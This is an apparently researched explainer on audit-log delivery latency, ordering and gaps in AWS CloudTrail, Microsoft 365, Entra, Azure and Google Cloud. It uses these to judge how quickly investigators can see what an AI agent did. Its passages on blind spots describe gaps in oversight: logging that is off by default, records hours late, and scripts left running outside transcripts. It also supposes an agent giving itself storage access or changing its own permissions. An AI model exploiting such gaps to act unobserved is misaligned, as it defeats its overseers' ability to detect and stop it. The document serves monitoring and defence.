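# Delivery latency, ordering and completeness of cloud and SaaS audit events

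## What is an audit event, and what happens to it before anyone can read it?

Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing, storage and databases over the internet. Software as a service (SaaS) providers do the same with finished applications such as email or document storage. Both keep the customer's files and settings on their own machines, and almost every change to them goes through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that a program can send to the provider. Clicking a button in a web console usually sends such a request, and scripts and AI agents send them too.

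An audit event, or audit record, is one log entry stating who did what to which resource, when, and with what result. The provider, not the customer, writes it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* lists some logs that the customer cannot switch off, including the log of changes to settings. Audit records are useful as evidence because the person or program under investigation did not write them. However, nobody outside the provider can speed up a record's delivery or add one that the provider never wrote.

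The same audit system covers AI agents with little change. AWS runs servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call outside tools. One of these servers gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS APIs. AWS designed the servers to work with the customer's existing permissions, so an agent's request goes through the same checks as a person's and is recorded in the same audit log.

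### The contents of a record

CloudTrail is the AWS service that keeps audit events. The record below is shortened from a sample in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. In it, a user named Mary_Major turns on a trail, the setting that sends chosen events to the customer's own storage.

```
{
  "eventID": "eae87c48-d421-4626-94f5-EXAMPLEac994",
  "eventTime": "2023-07-19T21:33:41Z",
  "userIdentity": { "type": "IAMUser", "userName": "Mary_Major" },
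  "eventName": "StartLogging",
  "requestParameters": { "name": "myTrail" },
  "responseElements": null,
  "managementEvent": true
}
```

The `userIdentity` field identifies the actor. The full sample also gives the access key and when the user's session began, about 22 minutes before the action, which helps an investigator group actions by session. The actor field needs more careful reading when an agent is involved. One of AWS's own hosted agents makes its calls under a role, a set of permissions that a user or program takes on temporarily. AWS logs those calls under the role and puts the human user's identifier in a separate field, `sourceIdentity`. Searching that field for a person's identifier finds everything they initiated.

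The action is the `eventName`, and the resource in this case is the trail named in the request parameters. Many records also carry a separate list of resources. The result is less obvious, because the sample has no field for success. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines an `errorCode` field that appears only when a request fails, so its absence normally means the request succeeded. Some services put error information under `responseElements` instead, and a careful reader checks both. CloudTrail also records refused requests, so an investigator can learn what an agent tried and failed to do.

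The `eventTime` is when the request finished rather than when it began, and it comes from the clock of the host that served the request. AWS services generally synchronise these clocks, but records from different hosts still carry times from different clocks. The time in the sample is also precise only to the second, and an agent can make several calls in a second.

CloudTrail gives every event record a unique `eventID`, but one action can produce more than one record. If Bob encrypts something with a key that belongs to Alice's account, each of their accounts receives a record with its own `eventID`, and both records have the same `sharedEventID`. CloudTrail can also issue a later record that corrects an earlier one and refers to the original `eventID`.

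AWS's sample record of a call through its MCP server includes a copy of the agent's request and a session ID. These should make it much easier to match the audit log with the session transcript, where the software running the agent records tool calls and their results. The match is not quite automatic because CloudTrail drops the prefix from tool names, so `aws___retrieve_skill` in the agent's software becomes `retrieve_skill` in the audit log.

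### Management events and data events

A management event records a change to or query about resources and settings, such as creating a server or changing a permission. A data event records an operation on the content of a resource. AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* gives the examples of reading, writing and deleting stored files, running a function, and changing an item in a database table.

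Data events are often very numerous, and according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, a trail logs management events by default but not data events. If an agent gave itself access to a storage bucket and then read a thousand files from it, a default trail would record the permission change but none of the reads. AWS also labels its sample record of an agent's MCP call as a data event, so the customer would have to turn on logging for those calls too.

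Google divides events differently. Its Admin Activity logs, which are always on, cover changes to settings. Its Data Access logs cover operations on content and queries about settings, and they are off until the customer enables them, except for the BigQuery database service. So if an agent looks through an account's permissions before it changes anything, AWS treats the queries as management events, while Google puts them in the Data Access logs, which may well be off. Calls through Google's own MCP servers also go into the Data Access logs.

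### From action to searchable record

After a request finishes, the service that handled it produces the record, if it logs that kind of operation. An outage can prevent the service from logging an event. CloudTrail has a reason code for this, though AWS calls it exceptionally rare. Part of a record can also be missing. When the request parameters exceed a size limit, CloudTrail omits them, so the record shows that a request took place but not what was in it.

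The provider usually holds a new record in a buffer, then sends it on with others. This delays the record, and gathering records from many machines disrupts their order. According to Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API reference*, Microsoft 365 collects records from many servers and datacenters into content blobs, batches that the customer can download, and a later blob can contain actions older than those in an earlier one. Buffers also guard against loss. Google's Log Router, which decides where each log entry goes, keeps a temporary copy so that a short disruption does not destroy the entry. Google Cloud's *Route log entries* warns that this copy does not protect against errors in the customer's own configuration.

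Delivery moves the batch to a place where the customer can read it. An AWS trail delivers to a storage bucket, and AWS's *How CloudTrail works* explains that CloudTrail keeps trying for a time if the bucket is unreachable. Retries in general can create duplicates, which at-least-once delivery permits, because a sender that receives no confirmation cannot tell whether the first copy arrived. Google Cloud delivers through sinks, each with a filter and a destination. A misconfigured sink forwards nothing, and after it is repaired it forwards only entries that arrive from then on. SaaS events may not be delivered until the customer turns delivery on. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* notes that Workspace records reach Google Cloud only if the customer has enabled sharing between the two.

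A delivered record is not always searchable right away. Software first has to split it into fields, convert the fields to a common format and add them to an index. Google Cloud's *Timestamp definitions*, written for the company's security analysis product, distinguishes raw text search, which works soon after a record arrives, from indexed field search, which becomes available later. Automatic detection rules also need the indexed version, so an analyst who knows what to look for may find a record in the raw text before any alert goes off.

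Many customers copy the records into their own tools, often by asking the provider for new ones at intervals, and this makes it easy to miss records that arrive late. *O365 managment api sync new audit logs and delayed events*, a question on Microsoft's support site, describes a program that noted the time of the last event it had seen and next time took only later events. Records from the previous night then turned up in that morning's blobs, and the program would have skipped them. It is better to request records by the time each blob became available, which is how Microsoft's interface defines its time range. Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability* says that the company's collectors also deliberately run some way behind the present, often in several parallel streams that look back over different periods. This catches more late records, but the customer waits longer for all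 records. The customer's tool then has to index them, which adds more delay.

Search is the last step, and it can miss records without any sign of failure. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* explains that in Microsoft 365 a misspelt operation name returns no results, and a keyword search covers only the indexed part of each record. Results also depend on the searcher's permissions. An administrator whose access is limited to certain units of the organisation sees the records of users in those units but not those of system and other non-user accounts. That administrator would therefore not see the records of an agent running under a non-user account.

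### Event time, arrival time and delivery latency

Event time is the time that the record gives for the action. Arrival time is the time at which the customer can first read the record through a given channel. Delivery latency is arrival time minus event time. With invented numbers, for one record and two channels:

- Storage bucket: event time 14:02:10, arrival time 14:09:40, delivery latency 7 minutes 30 seconds.
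- Search in the customer's own tool: event time 14:02:10, arrival time 14:21:10, delivery latency 19 minutes.

A latency figure therefore means little without the name of the channel. Latency can also be hard to measure. AWS CloudTrail records have no field for arrival time, so the customer has to note when each file appears. Google Cloud adds a `receiveTimestamp` to each log entry, but this is when the logging service received the entry, which may be earlier than when a reader can see it.

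Azure Monitor, Microsoft's service for collecting and analysing logs, keeps three times for each record: when it was created, when it was received and when it became available for queries. But if the creation time is more than two days before receipt, Microsoft replaces it with the time of receipt. A record that arrives three days late would then have the wrong event time and appear to have a latency close to zero.

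### Coverage gaps, record loss and retrieval gaps

A coverage gap is an action for which no audit record is ever produced, so waiting or searching for one later will not help. Google Cloud, for instance, writes no audit logs for resources that are open to the public. Data events are also coverage gaps if the customer never enabled logging for them, although the customer could have prevented these gaps.

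Record loss means that a record was produced but disappeared before it reached the customer's log. A misconfigured sink causes such loss at its destination. Another copy may still exist, because several Google sinks can each forward the same entry, and AWS keeps a history of recent management events that does not depend on the customer's trails.

A retrieval gap occurs when a record exists in the log but is missing from a search or download. The misspelt operation name is one cause. Another is stopping a subscription to Microsoft's content blobs and later restarting it. The customer cannot retrieve the blobs from the interval through that interface, but a search of the audit log itself should still find the records. A retrieval gap is the easiest of these problems to repair, provided someone suspects it exists.

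In every case the investigator finds no record, which is also what they find when a record is merely late. This is a problem when they are investigating an agent session, which is everything one AI agent did during one run under the credentials it was given. An agent can make many calls in a minute, and its credentials keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. If the records arrive within minutes, the investigator may still be able to stop the run and limit the damage. The session transcript is usually available sooner, but it may omit some activity, such as calls made by a script that the agent started and left running. The audit log can show those calls, but until its records have arrived, the lack of a deletion record could mean either that the agent deleted nothing or that the record is late.

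## How long do AWS CloudTrail events take to arrive?

A CloudTrail record usually reaches the customer's storage bucket within about five minutes of the action. AWS does not guarantee this, and during some of its outages records have arrived hours late. Customers can also read the records through other channels, but AWS gives only a vague description of the delay, or no figure, for most of them.

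### What AWS promises

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers logs "within an average of about 5 minutes" of an API call, but AWS does not guarantee this. The wording is not quite clear, but if five minutes is a true average, many records must take longer. In its FAQ, AWS writes that an event typically arrives within five minutes, which would make five minutes closer to an upper limit. The one detailed measurement, described below, fits the FAQ better.

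CloudTrail delivers log files about every five minutes. It delivers none if the account made no calls, so a period without files can mean that there was no activity.

AWS used to give a figure of 15 minutes for the delivery of CloudTrail events, but now gives an average of about five. *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) dates the change to March 2023, when AWS revised its documentation. Delivery did not necessarily become faster that month, since AWS may only have replaced an old, cautious figure. For the China Regions, AWS's user guide gives the newer average, but its *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* page still says that events typically arrive within 15 minutes. AWS probably updated the guide and forgot the FAQ, but customers in China would be wise to plan for 15 minutes until they have measured the delay themselves.

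AWS's note on delivery time also refers readers to CloudTrail's service level agreement (SLA), a performance commitment under which customers receive a bill credit if AWS misses it. AWS generally states these commitments as monthly uptime percentages. The figure for CloudTrail is 99.9% in Chiang's list of AWS service levels, which would allow about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. But a service can be up all month while some of its records arrive late. Cox found no SLA for the delivery delay, which is consistent with AWS's statement that it does not guarantee the delivery time.

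### What one company measured

Sam Cox works at Tracebit, a security company that watches CloudTrail logs for signs of intrusion. Tracebit's software processes a record within seconds of delivery, so CloudTrail's delay accounts for most of the time between an action and an alert. Cox wanted to know how long that delay was.

Cox used the time each log file was last modified in S3, AWS's file storage service, in place of the missing arrival time. Athena, an AWS tool for querying stored files, provides this time as an extra column, so a short query can subtract the event time from the file time for every event in the log. This works only on the original files, because a copied file gets a new modification time.

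The data covered one week of activity in Tracebit's own AWS accounts:

- The mean delay was about 2.5 minutes.
- The 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of events did not exceed, was just over 5 minutes.
- Fewer than 1 in 3,000 events took more than 10 minutes.
- The longest delay was more than 16 hours.

Most events, then, arrive sooner than AWS's average of five minutes. The rare long delays are more troubling. Cox examined the events that took several hours and found nothing that would explain the delay, so a customer cannot tell in advance which records will be late. Just under 1 in 3,000 records take more than ten minutes. An agent that makes 3,000 calls should therefore expect about one record to be that late, and it could be an important one.

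Events from EC2, which rents out servers, took twice as long to arrive on average as events from S3. Tracebit used S3 much more heavily than EC2 in most of its accounts, and Cox suspected that the number of events, rather than the service, caused the difference. To check, Cox compared events from a single service, STS, which issues temporary credentials, in the busiest and quietest Regions of Tracebit's busiest account. In the busy Region the mean delay was 2 minutes 44 seconds, and the delays were spread fairly evenly between zero and five minutes. In the quiet Region nearly every event took five minutes.

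Cox also looked separately at reads and writes of stored files, which are data events. These too nearly always arrived within just over five minutes, so data events don't appear to take longer than other events.

The data come from one company, and Cox warned that other workloads might give quite different results. A customer with far more traffic, or with accounts in other Regions, may see different delays. The figures for long delays are the least certain. CloudTrail delivers events in files, so a few late files could account for all of the late events, and another week might have had none or many more. The query would also have missed any events that had not arrived by the time Cox ran it.

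The study is also three years old, and later evidence is anecdotal. In *Why Does CloudTrail Take 10-15 Minutes to Log IAM User ConsoleLogin Failures?*, a question on AWS's public support forum, re:Post, a customer described waiting 10 to 15 minutes for failed sign-ins to appear in Event history and CloudWatch Logs. This does not show that CloudTrail has slowed down, because it is one person's report and the study measured delivery to S3. Cox published the queries, so customers who keep CloudTrail files in S3 can repeat the measurement on their own data.

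### A five-minute buffer

Why would a quiet Region be slower than a busy one? Cox had no access to AWS's internal design but suggested a simple model that fits the data:

1. The first event in an account and Region opens a buffer and starts a five-minute timer.
2. Any event that follows within the five minutes goes into the same buffer.
3. When the timer runs out, CloudTrail writes the buffer to a file, compresses it and uploads it to S3. The next event opens a new buffer.

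In this model, an event's delay depends on when it happens relative to the first event in its file. The first event waits the full five minutes, and an event two minutes later waits three. Cox tested this on a sample of 1,000 events from each account and Region, and the delays closely matched the prediction.

The mean delay follows from the model if events arrive at random. Some notation:

- T is the length of the timer, here 5 minutes.
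- r is the average number of events per minute in one account and Region.

The first event in each buffer waits T. While the buffer is open, rT more events arrive on average. Each of them is equally likely to fall anywhere in the five minutes, so these later events wait T/2 on average. One buffer therefore holds 1 + rT events on average, and their waiting times add up to T + rT × T/2. Dividing the total wait by the number of events gives

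mean delay = T(1 + rT/2) / (1 + rT)

Only the first event in each buffer waits the full five minutes, so the share of events that wait that long is 1/(1 + rT). The table gives results for three rates, calculated from the model rather than measured.

| Events per minute (r) | Average events per file | Mean delay | Share that wait the full 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.2 minutes | 67% |
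| 1 | 6 | 2.9 minutes | 17% |
| 10 | 51 | 2.5 minutes | 2% |

The mean approaches five minutes as events become rarer and two and a half as they become more frequent. Cox's findings agree with both limits. Nearly every event in the quiet Region took five minutes, and the mean across all accounts was about two and a half, as expected if most of the events came from busy places. The busy Region's mean of 2 minutes 44 seconds is what the formula gives for about two events per minute. If that Region had more traffic, as seems likely, the formula's answer is slightly too low. Upload time accounts for a little of the difference, since Cox noted that the 95th percentile was always a few seconds over five minutes. Real events also don't arrive at random, as the formula assumes they do.

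That last point matters for AI agents, which often make many calls in a short time. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls within one minute in a Region with no other activity. The first call opens a buffer, and all 40 records arrive together five minutes later, after waiting between four and five minutes each, or about four and a half on average. With r = 40, the formula would give two and a half minutes, because it assumes that the traffic never stops. For a short agent session in a quiet account, five minutes is the safer estimate.

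The model is too simple. Cox pointed out that each file has a size limit of 50 MB, so a very busy account receives more than one file in five minutes. The model also cannot produce a delay much longer than five minutes, so the delays of more than ten minutes must have had some other cause, perhaps a failed upload that CloudTrail had to repeat or a fault in the service that produced the record.

Customers cannot shorten the timer. According to the accepted answer on AWS re:Post, the interval is the same for everyone, and CloudTrail needs to batch events to stay reliable during a heavy attack or a partial failure. Cox suggested a possible workaround for quiet Regions: making a harmless call every 30 seconds or so. A buffer would then be open most of the time, and other events would often join it partway through. Under the model, the mean delay for an occasional event would fall from five minutes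 to less than three. Cox did not test the idea, and it would not shorten the worst normal delay, because an event that opened a buffer would still wait five minutes.

### The other channels

A trail can send events to S3, CloudWatch Logs and EventBridge. Some events are available without a trail. AWS describes the delay for each channel in very different terms, so it is hard to tell from the documentation which is fastest.

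| Channel | What the customer gets | Delay, as AWS describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket (S3) | Log files with all the events chosen for the trail | About 5 minutes on average, no guarantee |
| CloudWatch Logs | Events in AWS's service for searching logs and setting alarms | No separate figure through a trail; "real-time" if delivered directly |
| EventBridge | Events passed on to programs that react to them | No figure from action to delivery |
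| Event history | The last 90 days of management events, one Region at a time | No separate figure |
| CloudTrail Lake | A store that accepts database queries | "Near real-time" |
| Insights events | Notices of unusual activity | Typically within 30 minutes |

The five-minute figure for the bucket assumes that the customer has set the bucket up correctly. If CloudTrail cannot reach the bucket, it retries for 30 days, so a customer who fixes a wrong setting after two weeks could receive records that are two weeks late. CloudTrail can notify the customer when each new file arrives. Without notifications, the customer's software has to check the bucket at intervals, and checking every five minutes adds two and a half minutes on average.

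CloudWatch Logs can receive events through a trail or directly from CloudTrail. In its FAQ, AWS advertises "real-time log collection" as an advantage of direct delivery but gives no latency figure. In the *Amazon CloudWatch Service Level Agreement*, AWS commits to 99.9% monthly uptime for the API calls that send logs to CloudWatch, but this commitment doesn't cover how long CloudTrail holds a record before sending it.

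EventBridge is the natural choice for an automatic response, such as revoking an agent's credentials when it deletes something. Its built-in latency metric measures the time from an event's entry into EventBridge to its successful delivery to the target (AWS, 2024). This can reveal a slow or overloaded target, but it excludes any delay before the event reaches EventBridge, so the metric can show a fraction of a second for a record that is already minutes old. To measure the full delivery latency, the receiving program has to record its own clock time when the event arrives. EventBridge's 99.99% SLA is higher than CloudTrail's, but both SLAs cover uptime, not latency.

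Event history works without a trail, but neither AWS's FAQ nor its CloudTrail overview gives the time an event takes to appear in Event history. The forum report of 10 to 15 minutes mentions Event history, but it provides too little evidence for an estimate.

AWS closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to its *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS will make only critical bug fixes and security updates. If an organisation set up Lake separately for each account, Lake will not take in records from accounts the organisation adds later, so records from a new account for its AI agents would be missing from the store.

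AWS recommends CloudWatch as the replacement. Like Lake, it can take in events that arrive late, but only if they come directly from CloudTrail rather than through a trail. Customers have to turn on direct delivery separately in each Region.

Insights events record unusual activity rather than individual actions. CloudTrail measures an account's normal rate of calls and errors, and issues an Insights event when the rate departs from it. The event typically reaches the bucket within 30 minutes of the unusual activity, according to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*. The first events can take much longer. AWS's *Delivery of Insights events* gives a wait of up to 36 hours after a customer turns the feature on for a trail, and up to seven days for a store in CloudTrail Lake. The same waits apply if the customer turns Insights off and on again. Turning on Insights after an agent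 has started to misbehave is therefore of little use.

### Outages that delayed records for hours

The largest known delays come from faults at AWS. These faults are hard to study because AWS publishes a detailed summary only when an outage has broad and significant effects, and its public dashboard keeps only 12 months of history. For smaller incidents, the best remaining evidence is often a copy of AWS's notices made by IsDown, a company that tracks the status pages of online services.

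IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2022) reproduces an AWS notice from 16 August 2022. At 1:07 pm Pacific time, AWS reported that CloudTrail in its Northern Virginia Region had been processing events late since 9:33 am, with delays of up to four hours. AWS expected to clear the backlog by 3:30 pm. AWS has published no detailed summary of the incident, so the cause remains unknown.

An outage on 7 December 2021 caused longer delays. At 9:21 pm, according to IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2021), AWS warned that some records of calls made between 7:35 am and 6:05 pm might still be delayed and would arrive in the coming hours. Any of those records still missing at that point were already between 3 and 14 hours late. AWS also stopped EventBridge deliveries in the Region for a few minutes that afternoon, then resumed them with delays.

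A year earlier, a fault in Kinesis, AWS's data streaming service, had a similar effect. AWS's notices in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2020) describe errors and late event deliveries from 5:15 am to 9:30 pm on 25 November. After everything else had recovered, AWS needed several more hours to deliver the backlog of CloudTrail events.

The major outage of October 2025 also delayed CloudTrail records, but it is unclear by how much. It began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 pm on 19 October, when an automated system left DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on, without a working network address. AWS's updates in IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2025) mention a CloudTrail backlog at 3:35 am, and AWS was still clearing it at 5:48 am, six hours after the outage began. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* explains the cause but gives no figure for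 CloudTrail's delay.

Faults in Northern Virginia can affect customers who keep their servers elsewhere. Some AWS services have a single global endpoint, and CloudTrail captures their events in that endpoint's Region. During the October 2025 outage, AWS named updates to IAM, its permissions service, among the global features that depended on Northern Virginia. If an agent in Europe changed its own permissions during such an outage, the record of that change could arrive late even if records of its other actions arrived on time.

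In March 2023 AWS also investigated late deliveries to some customers' buckets in another Region, AP-SOUTH-1, according to IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). IsDown's *Is AWS CloudTrail Down?* counts 17 incidents that affected CloudTrail worldwide between May 2020 and October 2026, or about one every four or five months. Some may not have delayed records, because the count includes general faults such as lost network traffic in Spain. IsDown's durations also don't reliably indicate how late records arrived. It lists the August 2022 incident as lasting four minutes, but AWS's notice reported delays of up to four hours.

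Long delays can also occur without a major outage. AWS lists no detailed summary for any incident between June 2023 and July 2024, when Cox's 16-hour delay occurred. A smaller fault may have caused the delay, but customers watching only for news of major outages would have had no warning.

While CloudTrail recovers from an outage, new events may arrive normally even though older ones are still delayed. In August 2022, AWS was processing new events immediately while it still had more than two hours of backlog to clear. The same thing happened in October 2025. An investigator who sees new events arriving might reasonably conclude that the log is up to date when events from the outage are still missing.

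Another Kinesis fault, on 30 July 2024, shows how large this gap can become in the channels that carry CloudTrail's records. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*, CloudWatch Logs was handling most requests normally by 7:21 pm, about four and a half hours after the trouble began. But it processed the newest logs first and did not finish the older ones until 5:50 the next morning. AWS did not clear the backlog of S3 notifications about changes to stored files until almost 36 hours after the start. AWS does not mention CloudTrail in this summary, so the log files themselves may have arrived on time. But if a customer's software waited for an S3 notification before opening each file, it could have read records many hours after they reached the bucket.

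## How long do Microsoft and Google audit records take to arrive?

Microsoft 365 records typically take 60 to 90 minutes to appear in the audit log, compared with about five minutes for CloudTrail. Records from Azure and most of Google Workspace usually arrive within minutes. Neither company guarantees a delivery time. The delay depends on which service produced the record and where the customer reads it, so an action can appear in one log hours before it appears in another.

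### Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365's unified audit log holds records from Exchange (email), SharePoint and OneDrive (files), Teams (chat and meetings) and many smaller services. Microsoft says the delay is typically 60 to 90 minutes for core services such as the first four. Records from other services may take longer, and Microsoft gives no figure for them. It does not commit to a time for any service, because a server outage or another fault outside the audit system can delay records.

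Microsoft's audit records arrive late partly because the company has to gather them from many servers. Because of this delay, Paul Robichaux advises readers of Practical 365, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, to use the log to investigate past events rather than to monitor activity as it happens. An agent that makes ten calls a minute could make 600 to 900 calls before the record of its first one appeared.

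Customers and software vendors have reported both shorter and longer delays. Netwrix, which sells auditing software, tells customers in *Why do I receive my SharePoint Online audit data too late* to expect SharePoint events after about 15 minutes. In March 2020, a customer copying Office records into Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring product, saw delays of up to 90 minutes. Part of that delay may have come from Sentinel, which has to fetch and index the records. Neither report includes enough data to test Microsoft's figure, but Netwrix's 15 minutes suggests it may be high for SharePoint.

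Searching can also take a while, because Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal, runs each search as a job that may have to wait in a queue. Each account can run ten jobs at once, but only one of them can be a search without filters. An investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for will probably have to run searches one at a time.

### Where "up to 24 hours" comes from

Many guides still give the delay for Microsoft 365 as "up to 24 hours". This figure comes from a table that Microsoft removed from its documentation in April 2022. The text survives in michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*, which collects latency figures that Microsoft has withdrawn. The table sorted services into those whose records could take up to 30 minutes and those whose records could take up to 24 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible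 for cyber security, lists similar figures in ASD's *Audit and Logging*:

- **Up to 30 minutes:** Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams, Power BI, Forms, Stream, Workplace Analytics and eDiscovery.
- **Up to 24 hours:** Entra ID (Microsoft's sign-in and identity service), Dynamics 365, Power Apps, Power Automate, Yammer and Sway.

For the core services, Microsoft's stated delay changed from a maximum of 30 minutes to a typical 60 to 90 minutes. The log did not necessarily become slower in April 2022. The Sentinel customer had seen delays of up to 90 minutes two years earlier, so the old maximum may have been too low.

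Some organizations still publish the old figures. ASD's page uses the name Entra ID, which Microsoft adopted in 2023, so someone updated the page after Microsoft withdrew the table but kept the figures. LevelBlue, a security company, tells its users to expect a delay of up to 30 minutes and sometimes 24 hours or more, and refers them to a table that is no longer on Microsoft's search page.

There is little evidence on whether a delay of a day is still realistic. Replying to *Logs are ingested with a delay in Graph API*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Vasil Michev wrote that records take from a few minutes to a day, depending on the service. Michev also runs michev.info, so the answer may partly reflect the old table. In *Delay*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, a user reported that one action took 12 hours to reach the audit log.

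For services on the 24-hour list, a day is still a sensible delay to plan for, since Microsoft's current wording sets no upper limit. If an agent works across several services, for example by sending emails and changing an automated workflow in Power Automate, the email records could be searchable within 90 minutes and the workflow records only the next day. For Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, a delay of a day would be unusual and probably a sign of a fault.

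Faults and maintenance can delay records for more than a day. Netwrix warns that records may be unavailable for a few days during Microsoft maintenance. LevelBlue treats a delay of more than five days as a possible fault and passes on Microsoft's advice to check its service health page.

The most extreme report concerns the Management Activity API, through which customers download content blobs. A customer who requested blobs from 15 and 16 January 2022 found a record among them dated 25 May 2021, nearly eight months earlier. It described a routine group update by a directory synchronisation program. Someone replied that Microsoft does sometimes fill in missing records later, but that eight months seemed excessive. The customer did not say whether the record had also arrived in May, so Microsoft may have sent it twice.

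### One sign-in, several delays

Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, authenticates people and programs signing in to Microsoft 365 and Azure. It keeps a sign-in log and an audit log of changes to users, groups and roles. Microsoft also copies Entra records into the unified audit log, where they arrive much later.

| Where the customer looks for a sign-in | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| Entra's own sign-in log | 95% of records within 2 minutes and 99% within 5 (withdrawn) |
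| Unified audit log | Up to 24 hours (withdrawn); now possibly longer than 60 to 90 minutes |
| Details of multifactor authentication | Up to 2 hours, though rarely that long |
| "Last sign-in" property of a user account | Up to 24 hours |

According to michev.info, Microsoft's figures of two and five minutes date from 2019 or earlier and were still online in October 2022. Microsoft later merged the page that listed them into another, which has no latency figures. The two withdrawn figures for a sign-in are consistent, because the 24 hours included the time Microsoft needed to copy the record into the unified audit log. An investigator who searches only the unified log could therefore wait most of a day for a record that reached Entra's log within minutes.

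Records can still arrive late when the 99th percentile is five minutes. If an agent signs in 100 times and each record has an independent 1% chance of taking more than five minutes, the chance that all 100 arrive within five minutes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The real chance is probably higher, because a slow queue would delay many records at once and leave other periods free of delays.

Microsoft's current documentation describes how sign-in records are delivered but gives no percentiles for the delay. Log processors read each sign-in and put it in a storage queue. Other systems then process it and pass it to services such as Azure Monitor and Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 data. A delay at any stage makes the record late. In *How long does/should a Sign-In Log take to show in Sign-In Logs?*, another question on Microsoft's support site, Andy David wrote in 2023 that sign-ins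 usually appear within 15 minutes. Jose Benjamin Solis Nolasco gave 5 to 15 minutes in 2025 and added that Microsoft offers no strict guarantee.

A sign-in record can also arrive before it is complete. Microsoft can take up to two hours to combine the steps of multifactor authentication, such as a password and then a code, into one record. Until then, an investigator may see the sign-in but not how the user proved their identity.

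Microsoft may take up to 24 hours to update the "last sign-in" property, which is meant to help administrators find unused accounts. The sign-in log is therefore a better place to check whether an agent has used a particular account today.

### Two tests of Entra's delays

In April 2025 a blogger measured the delay by hand. ogmini (2025), in *David Cowen Sunday Funday Challenge*, performed five actions in a small business's Microsoft 365 account, noted the time of each, and refreshed the log page until the record appeared. The results were:

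- Successful sign-in: 3 minutes 54 seconds.
- Failed sign-in: 3 minutes 54 seconds.
- Deleting a user: about 2 minutes.
- Adding a user: 57 seconds.
- Giving a user an administrator role: 1 minute 15 seconds.

These times fit the withdrawn figure of five minutes for 99% of records and Microsoft's advice to wait five minutes before looking for a sign-in. The event times in the sign-in log were accurate to within a second or two. The successful sign-in produced four records, one of them marked as interrupted, so counting records can overstate how often an agent signed in.

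But ogmini tried each action only once, on one account, and five trials are too few to show how often a record takes much longer. The times may also be slightly too long, since a record could have appeared some seconds before the refresh that showed it. ogmini lists the deleted user's record as appearing eight minutes before the deletion. This must be a typing error, so the two-minute figure relies on ogmini's summary.

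*Graph API event availability latency* (Lytle, 2023) reports much worse results from a customer's program that collected records continuously from Microsoft Graph, requesting each time window about ten minutes after it ended. Some records were missing, so Lytle's team requested the same windows again two hours and eight hours later and counted the records that had appeared since. Over a 24-hour period, the share of late records ranged from 0.01% to 20%.

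Lytle's results may differ from ogmini's for three reasons. Lytle's program collected records continuously, so it could catch bad periods that ogmini's five trials would have missed. It also used the API, while ogmini used the web page because API access to the logs needs a more expensive licence. Finally, Lytle's program collected security alerts and risk detections as well as sign-ins and account changes. Microsoft can revise an alert hours after the activity it describes. If Microsoft discovers a risk in a sign-in, it publishes a second, nearly identical record. Some of Lytle's late records may therefore have been new versions of old ones. Lytle gave no separate figures for each type, so the share of ordinary sign-in records that arrived late is unknown.

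Security companies' settings are indirect evidence that long delays occur. Secureworks runs parallel streams that look back as far as several hours for Entra records and 240 minutes for Azure's activity log. Microsoft limits the number of requests, so Secureworks presumably finds enough late records to justify the repeated ones. After collection, batching and indexing can add tens of minutes before customers can search the records.

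### Azure and Microsoft Graph

Azure's activity log records management events, such as the creation of a server or a change to a password store's access policy. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* says entries are usually available within 3 to 20 minutes. Azure records data events in separate resource logs, which the customer has to turn on. Microsoft says these take 3 to 10 minutes to arrive, depending on the service. Azure's SQL database service, for example, supplies its logs every five minutes.

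Microsoft seems to have made the last part of this process faster. An older edition of Microsoft's *Log data ingestion time in Azure Monitor* gave an average of 20 seconds to 3 minutes for processing, and the newer one gives less than 10 seconds. In the older system, indexing took about five minutes when there were few records and less when there were many, because Azure waited until it had enough to index together. Cox found the same pattern in CloudTrail, where quiet Regions were slower than busy ones. However, both editions give 3 to 20 minutes for the activity log, so most of its delay probably arises before the records reach Azure Monitor.

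Customers who send their Azure records to Log Analytics, the part of Azure Monitor that stores and searches logs, can measure the delay themselves. This query, adapted from Microsoft's examples, gives the delay for the past week's activity log entries:

```
AzureActivity
| where TimeGenerated > ago(7d)
| extend delay = ingestion_time() - TimeGenerated
| summarize percentiles(delay, 50, 95, 99)
```

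Here `TimeGenerated` is the event time and `ingestion_time()` is when the record became available for queries. For Entra sign-ins, however, `TimeGenerated` is when Log Analytics received and published the entry, so the same method would omit nearly all of the delay. The query should instead use `CreatedDateTime`, which holds the actual time of the sign-in.

The normal range does not hold during a fault. At 20:36 UTC on 29 January 2021, Microsoft (2021) announced that some activity log entries were arriving late. It traced the start of the problem to 02:00, so customers who checked its notices would have seen no warning for more than 18 hours. It posted its final update at 00:45 the next morning.

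Microsoft Graph has its own activity log, which could be very useful for investigating an agent. It records every request that Graph receives for a customer's organisation, including read-only requests. Each record gives the application, the address requested, whether the request succeeded, and an identifier that links it to a sign-in. Microsoft delivers these records within 30 minutes in most regions, though a few may take up to two hours. The unified audit log is slower, typically taking 60 to 90 minutes. The customer has to turn the Graph log on, and needs a premium Entra licence and an Azure subscription. The Graph log covers only requests made through Graph, so an agent that reached the same files another way would leave no record there.

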